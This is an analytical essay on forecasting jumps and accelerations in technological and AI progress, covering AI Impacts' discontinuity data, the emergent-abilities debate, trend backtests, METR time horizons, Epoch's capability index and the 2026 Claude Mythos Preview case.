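AI Impacts selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes the results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Only two of the 38 trends, image recognition and the strength of chess programs, concern AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

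Jumps were much more common in trends about a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 had 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose had a large jump. Six trends are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people rarely try to maximise a single feature, so one project with unusual aims can break the record easily. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Its designers wanted to frighten Parisians, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in return for range. Nuclear weapons similarly brought an enormous jump in explosive energy per kilogram, but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

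Grace also found that jumps often coincide with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic appeared and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue.

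Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The two findings partly overlap, because a faster rate of progress can make the next record look like a jump when records are years apart. There are also clear exceptions. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

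### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps, including those in aviation, printing and radar, seemed big, which gives a base rate of 24%. Sempere then assumed that a third of the twelve would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which gives a rate of 4 in 50, or 8%.

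The gap between 8% and 24% therefore comes from a guess about how strict to be. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 12 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%.

Critics questioned some of the twelve cases. One is a new type of transistor, which Sempere had marked only as a "maybe". It was slower and less reliable than its rivals at first, and the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate. An AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that the categories differ in breadth, from robotics to condoms. A broad category contains more separate trends, so it is more likely to include a jump. If each of ten trends has a 3% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. A forecaster who uses Sempere's 24% for "AI" is therefore estimating the chance of a jump somewhere in AI, possibly in an unimportant ability.

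Another critic accepted a 24% chance of a jump over a technology's whole history but noted that the chance at a particular point, such as when AI reaches human level, must be much lower. Sempere estimated the chance in a single year at about 1% for technologies that have a large, robust jump at some point, and about 0.1% overall. This matches the AI Impacts figure, but it depends on the same guess about strictness, so the match only weakly confirms it.

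Others objected to counting jumps at all. One argued that almost any development looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival could still surprise a distant country. This test is sensible for someone preparing for a jump, but it makes the number of jumps counted depend on who was paying attention.

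### A different curve can remove a jump

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If the record had been growing at an illustrative rate of 0.4% a year, a fivefold increase would take about 400 years. AI Impacts measured a discontinuity of roughly that size, using the largest British warships to estimate the earlier trend.

But the warships had been growing faster and faster, close to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. On such a curve, size is inversely proportional to the time left before the fixed date. If a ship built with 15 years left is five times as large as the curve predicts, it has the size predicted for when 3 years are left, so it is 12 years early.

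The hyperbola also removes all the other jumps of more than ten years from the warship trends. But it implies ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s, so few people would have trusted it as a forecast. Someone who chooses the curve after seeing the last point can make almost any jump look bigger or smaller, which is another form of hindsight. It is fairer to choose the shape of the curve using only the earlier data.

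### Steady progress can cross a threshold

Aeroplanes became faster fairly steadily after 1903, but none could hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

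For intercontinental missiles, the threshold made a jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to go far. By a simplified calculation, crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier plane in the record flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross the ocean was certain to beat it by a huge margin. Anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets separately could have predicted this jump.

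AlexNet may be a similar case. Neural networks had already succeeded with handwriting and traffic signs, but those successes did not affect the ImageNet error rate until 2012, just as aeroplanes did not appear in the Atlantic record until 1919. A forecaster can look for similar cases today by tracking a new method on the tasks it can already do, as well as the record it has yet to challenge.

### All-or-nothing scoring

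A test can also hide gradual progress by giving no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all ten must be right, and a model gets each one right with independent probability p. Then its chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
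| 99% | 90% |

When a question takes ten correct steps to answer, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step seems to have made hardly any progress, while a later improvement from 80% to 95% raises its score from 11% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets half of its steps right has about a 91% chance of answering none correctly, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

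A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter, because many jobs are worth little until every step is right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task a model can complete with a success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it complete tasks about ten times as long.

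In real models, though, the chance of error changes during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect of earlier mistakes. The formula therefore explains well why small gains can look sudden, but it is a poor way to calculate how long a task a particular model can manage.

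### The dispute over emergent abilities

Many of the reported jumps in the history of language models are "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

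Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which require either an exact match or the right choice from a list. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, it improved smoothly. When they kept the strict score but added more questions, the small models turned out to do better than chance.

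Three-digit addition is another well-known case on which to try their argument. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If a correct answer needs three correct digits, each equally hard, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score.

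| Parameters | Correct answers | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of correct answers rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size at first and by about 19 later. This apparent acceleration disappears when accuracy is measured per digit, because the gain then slows from about 19 points per doubling to 13. The per-digit figures depend on the assumption that all digits are equally hard, which is crude because addition involves carrying.

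Scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a continuous measure of error improved while accuracy was still at chance, but they said this does not help predict where accuracy will start to rise sharply. Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can be meaningless. A model that answers 2,724 when the sum is 9,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also list tasks, such as translation from French, on which performance jumped even with partial credit. They think Schaeffer and colleagues set too strict a standard for calling a result emergent. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, against a threshold of 100.

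*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a similar result for two large multiple-choice tests. Performance began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy or the probability the model gave to the right answer.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits evidence from both sides. They trained hundreds of small Transformers of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in their training. At many sizes, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model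 size.

Most published histories include only one training run of each size. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump, a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the ability disappear. The jump in each history would be real, but its date would depend partly on chance.

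The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. They also found that no run succeeded below a certain size, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. They tested language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and simulated new runs by resetting the upper part of a trained model. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model, so it is unclear how much luck matters for those models.

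Berti and colleagues describe two other studies from 2025 that seem to conflict. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on 12 tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. But if different families of models gain an ability at different sizes, averaging over them will produce a gradual curve. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models abruptly began to memorise the facts once they were large enough, even by a continuous measure. This is good evidence that some transitions are real, though the setting was much simpler than normal training.

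*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. The safety report's example is the addition of large numbers, which improved sharply when people prompted models to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so a curve of performance against size would not have predicted it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple formula in compute under controlled conditions, but that later stages of training also produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute.

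Only some of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed therefore count as jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a jump still appears when the scoring method, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) goes further and argues that sudden gains on a test don't establish emergence by themselves. For most of the 137 cases, researchers have not yet looked for a mechanism, according to Berti and colleagues.

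When researchers know the mechanism behind a jump, they may be able to predict it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small models would gain certain abilities in individual training runs by watching for an internal change that comes first. Howe also trained 33 models that could not gain the ability, to check for false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose early signs are already known, so it offers little help with a jump nobody has seen before.

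## Extrapolating a trend and testing it on later data

A forecaster who doesn't know what drives AI progress, such as why GPUs or datasets mattered, can still measure how fast it has been and assume that it will continue at the same speed. To test this approach, forecasters use a backtest, in which they apply a method only to data up to some past date and score its forecasts against what came later.

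### Cost trends in 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of backtests on technology costs. They collected yearly figures for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They judged this from the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore leaves out technologies such as nuclear power, whose costs rose, and may make extrapolation look better than it was.

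Their method takes the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. It then finds the average change per step over the last m steps and assumes that this will continue for τ more steps. In their simplest model, each year's change is a constant plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers the cost in every later year too. The variance of the forecast, which is its average squared error, is then

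variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the speed of past progress, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a line with the wrong slope moves steadily further from the truth. For a forecast four steps ahead:

from 4 past steps: K²(4 + 16/4) = 8K²

from 20 past steps: K²(4 + 16/20) = 4.8K²

The longer history cuts the variance by 40%, but even an endless history would leave 4K², because nobody can observe future shocks in advance.

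The forecaster must also estimate K, and a short series can easily look less variable than it is. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when they measure errors against the estimated K. This raises the result from 8 to 24 for the short history, but only from 4.8 to about 5.4 for the long one.

This matters for AI because most measures of AI capability cover only a few years. Counting in months instead of years does not solve the problem. Four years of monthly data provide 48 steps, but a four-year forecast also covers 48 steps, so the formula gives the same variance as it does with yearly data. Monthly data can improve the estimate of K, but only a longer record improves the estimate of the speed.

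With five past steps, Farmer and Lafond could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as in the simplest model. This seems to be mainly because good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks cancel out less often than they would if they were independent. Using up to 16 years of history made the forecasts more accurate, which suggests that each technology progressed at a fairly stable rate.

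Some of the trends changed abruptly. Farmer and Lafond left these breaks in the data, so their measured errors include the forecast errors that the breaks caused. They write that "every technology has its own story", but their method worked reasonably well without using those stories.

Adding a plausible cause of progress improved forecasts little. Wright's law, for example, relates a product's cost to the total number of units made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts using Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts using time alone, and that both usually erred in the same direction.

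### Two measures of AI progress

For AI, forecasters need a measure of ability that still works after models have mastered the older tests. One is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks several times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit this curve to each model's results:

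P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β describes how quickly the success rate falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and models usually need much less time than people. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the time horizon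 for messier work could be very different.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many existing tests on one scale. It uses a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, whereas METR bases the difficulty of a task on how long people take. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The ECI covers more kinds of tests than METR's time horizon, but a ten-point gain does not translate directly into human work.

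### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves predict four measures of AI progress: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML. One curve is a straight line, and another is a line that can bend once. A third has separate lines for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and for all other models. The other five get steeper over time, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, like the curve that fitted the warships.

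Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest data and scored its predictions on later data. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. Epoch chose six months as its main forecast horizon in advance, so it could not pick whichever horizon gave the most striking result.

Three of the measures had accelerated. On these, the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on WeirdML's conditions, which allow models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics,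 where computers can check answers, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

Several of the steepening curves did almost as well as the two lines. Epoch checked this by dropping parts of the data and seeing whether another curve then did best. Such near-ties matter little for a forecast six months ahead but a great deal for a longer one. Suppose two curves start at the same score today and both rise at 14 points a year, but one keeps that rate while the other's rate increases by 2 points a year every year. After six months they differ by a quarter of a point, far less than the uncertainty of about three points either way in one model's score. After four years they differ by 16 points.

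The backtest is also weaker evidence than it may appear. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024, so by April 2026 the test covered fewer than four separate six-month periods. Epoch fitted each curve only to early data but chose which curves to test after the acceleration. In June 2024 nobody outside the AI companies could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

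### When the break came

Epoch AI has published two different estimates of when the ECI sped up and by how much, one in an analysis of data up to December 2025 and the other in an analysis of data from September 2026.

| | Data up to December 2025 | Data from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Speed before | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Speed after | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
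| Method | Two lines that must meet | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |

The April date is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause, even though none had come out by then, because the earlier method requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden rise in level. The separate lines of the later analysis, if extended, cross in about February 2024. A method that requires a meeting point will therefore tend to put the break several months before the first reasoning model, even if that model caused it. The earlier estimate was also very uncertain. Its 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and its range for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

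In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. That is far below the ten-year minimum AI Impacts used for counting jumps. As with AlexNet, the faster progress afterwards was more important than the jump itself.

The cause cannot be identified more precisely from the timing, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a rough label for all these changes.

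### A forecast that fell short

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. A year later, the trend implies

1 hour × 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours

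Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the same tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is 3.6 times the forecast. At one doubling every seven months, models would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027. METR corrected a statistical mistake between publishing these two figures, but the correction changed older models' results only slightly.

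Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a capable model, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file. Counting only tasks that METR has never made public lowers the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimate by up to 35%. All of these figures are well above 3.3 hours. The failure also isn't limited to one unusual model, since GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about 5.9 hours in December 2025, when the trend implied about 2.6.

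The gap is smaller for the 80% horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies 10 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the trend, that should have grown to between 33 and 49 minutes a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes. Readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that the 80% results had stayed closer to a straight line. METR's researcher thinks the standard curve tends to overstate the 50% horizon of recent models and understate the 80% horizon, so the true gap at 50% is probably somewhat less than 3.6-fold.

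Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range mostly in 2024, which may have exaggerated the speed-up that year. But this can't explain the failed forecast, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond the easy range.

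Extrapolating from a more recent part of the record would have improved the forecast. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models alone.

| Doubling time | Data | Available in spring 2025? | Time horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 | Yes | 3.3 hours |
| 143 days | Models of 2024 | Yes | 5.9 hours |
| 131 days | 2023–2025, larger set of tasks | No | 6.9 hours |
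| 89 days | 2024–2025, larger set of tasks | No | 17 hours |

The last two rows use models that came out after February 2025, so they are not real forecasts. Even with that advantage, one is too low and the other too high. There were also good reasons to prefer the longer record before the outcome was known. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only seven leading models, and Farmer and Lafond had found that using more history usually improved forecasts. This is true when the speed of progress is stable, but after a break in the trend, the older data makes forecasts worse.

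METR warned in March 2025 that recent trends might predict the future better than those from before 2024. It was fairly confident only that time horizons were doubling one to four times a year. Starting from one hour, that range gives 2 to 16 hours after a year, which includes the result for Opus 4.6. People who quoted only the seven-month doubling time left out this range, which was the most accurate part of the forecast.

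The old trend also misled people at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative within about a month.

### Allowing for breaks

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. Starting from one hour, that implies 2.9 to 4.6 hours after a year, far below 12. But the interval covers only uncertainty about the past trend. It leaves out new shocks, and Kwa and colleagues warned that it also leaves out a major source of uncertainty, possible changes in the trend.

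Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how wide the range should have been. In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the natural logarithm. A seven-month doubling time is an improvement of 1.19 a year, so K would be about 0.92. With six years of history and a one-year horizon,

variance = 0.92² × (1 + 1/6) ≈ 1.0

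The standard deviation is then also about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, and an error at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in five. This estimate applies a relationship found in the costs of goods to a very different measure, and none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as time horizons did. Still, it suggests that a miss of this size is fairly ordinary when something changes so quickly, and that it would be a mistake to treat every such miss as the start of a new era.

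A wide forecast range allows for a break in the trend but does not predict one. The data up to the summer of 2024 would have looked the same whether or not reasoning models were about to arrive, so no curve fitted to them could have predicted the models' arrival. A slowdown is equally hard to predict. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

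A break in a trend takes time to confirm. If two ECI trends start at the same score and rise by 6 and 14 points a year, they will be six points apart after about nine months. Six points is roughly the width of the 90% interval for one leading model. In the data Epoch used in September 2026, no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June, although the trend had reached 164.5 by mid-August. That two-point shortfall is too small to indicate a slowdown. The time horizon can no longer be used to settle such questions, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It announced this limit in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

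A forecaster who wants to say more about the next break needs reasons from outside the trend. Kwa and colleagues listed several in 2025: training models to act more independently or automating AI research could speed up progress, while slower growth in compute could hold it back, especially if the gains from better methods also depend on compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which will have to slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of all compute. It also accepts that AI tools could speed up research enough to accelerate progress instead. Both arguments fit the same data points, so choosing between them requires knowing how much compute companies use for reinforcement learning and how much AI speeds up their researchers' work.

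## Judging an apparent jump as it happens: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, but did not release it to the public. In Anthropic's own tests, the model performed well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Forecasters had to decide whether this was another break in the trend. People soon offered several explanations, each with different implications for future models.

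### The size of the jump

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI. It includes internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In the system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

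5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

By AI Impacts' measure this is a discontinuity of less than half a year, compared with three to six years for AlexNet.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from that spring, makes the same result sound larger. It uses Anthropic's graph to estimate a rise of about 8 points since Opus 4.6. That is about six months of progress at the earlier rate, including the two months that had passed anyway. The title's "eight months" comes from multiplying those two months by Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up.

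Anthropic had published two such estimates, which the essay quotes. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86-fold) if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28-fold) if it breaks at Opus 4.6. Most of the difference comes from the date of the break. Mythos Preview's extra 5.8 points add about 16 points a year to the old rate if spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, but about 35 if spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. A later break gives a steeper line, and with only one model after Opus 4.6, no other data could confirm the new rate.

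Forecasters also tried to convert the score into a time horizon. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated about 40 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, applied the 4.28-fold speed-up and got 87 hours. It then calculated that one doubling a month would bring the time horizon to more than five working years by the end of 2026, though it did not consider this likely. In May, METR measured 16 hours or more, with a wide interval. That was at the limit of what its tasks could measure, so the result could not show which estimate was closer.

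### The explanations offered at the time

| Explanation | What to expect from later models |
|---|---|
| A fluke | A return to the old line |
| Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Faster progress at Anthropic until it draws level, but not for the field |
| A one-off increase in training compute | A single step up, then the old pace |
| An advance by human researchers | A single step up, unless more advances follow |
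| General skill at long tasks | Continued acceleration on such tasks |
| AI speeding up research | Continued acceleration, visible first in unreleased models |

Anthropic had been catching up with the trend for leading models on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.5 was about four points below it, and Opus 4.6 about two. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the index, when the trend was at 159.6. Todd had heard that 161 was slightly too high because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reader pointed out that the estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, not a separate measurement.

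The evidence for a one-off increase in compute was indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that its training took around 10^27 operations. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that the longer trend in training compute already predicted a training run of about that size.

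Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and credited the gains to them, concluding that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

The case for AI speeding up research rested largely on an informal staff poll on Slack. The average estimate across 130 responses was that Mythos Preview made people four times as productive. However, this describes the model's effect on its users, and its developers had worked mostly with weaker models. The median estimate for Opus 4.6 had been that it doubled productivity.

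Higher productivity also speeds up research by less than the same factor, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. One simple way to express this is

speed-up of progress = (gain in productivity)^e

where e is between 0 and 1. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one in its survey, or roughly 40-fold, which implies an e of about 0.19. Greenblatt thought that a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold, which implies about 0.40. Greenblatt also doubted the survey. *My picture of the present in AI* gives his estimate that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 and overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. All these figures are well below the threefold speed-up that Todd thought this explanation would require.

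### Early verdicts

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up and a one-off increase in compute, but could not rule out the others. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* judged the jump "likely to be an outlier", but still took it as a sign that very fast progress was more feasible. It tentatively gave even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error. This was weak evidence of a return to normal. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it could not show where Anthropic's next record would fall, and nine days was too short for help from Mythos Preview to have much effect on it. The result fits a one-off increase in compute fairly well, because models in the Opus series had stayed on the old line while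 a more expensive model had risen above it.

External cybersecurity tests made the jump look smaller. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted on a Microsoft test. On the tests that both models took, it was also level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. Even in cybersecurity, its best-known ability, Mythos Preview was at most slightly ahead of other models.

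### Where the next public models fell

Epoch AI does not list Mythos Preview, but its table covers the models that came out around it and afterwards.

| Model | Release, 2026 | ECI | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | +0.5 |
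| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | −2.1 |

With Fable 5, Anthropic took the lead without moving far from the common trend, as the catching-up explanation implied. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both were, but by much less than the uncertainty. At Fable 5's release date, the 90% interval for a new leading model was 158.9 to 166.9.

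The apparent speed again depends on the dates compared. Epoch's record rose by 12.2 points between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year. Fable 5 still held the record in mid-August, so the rate from October to mid-August was 14 points a year, the same as the long-run trend.

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed some information about an unreleased model, Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quoted the company's statement that Model 2 did not show a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a model that came after Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspected that the score understated Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic had built it for internal use and it did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. Still, at the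 end of the summer, the published scores looked more like a single jump than a new trend.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November METR published contrary evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

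The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern.

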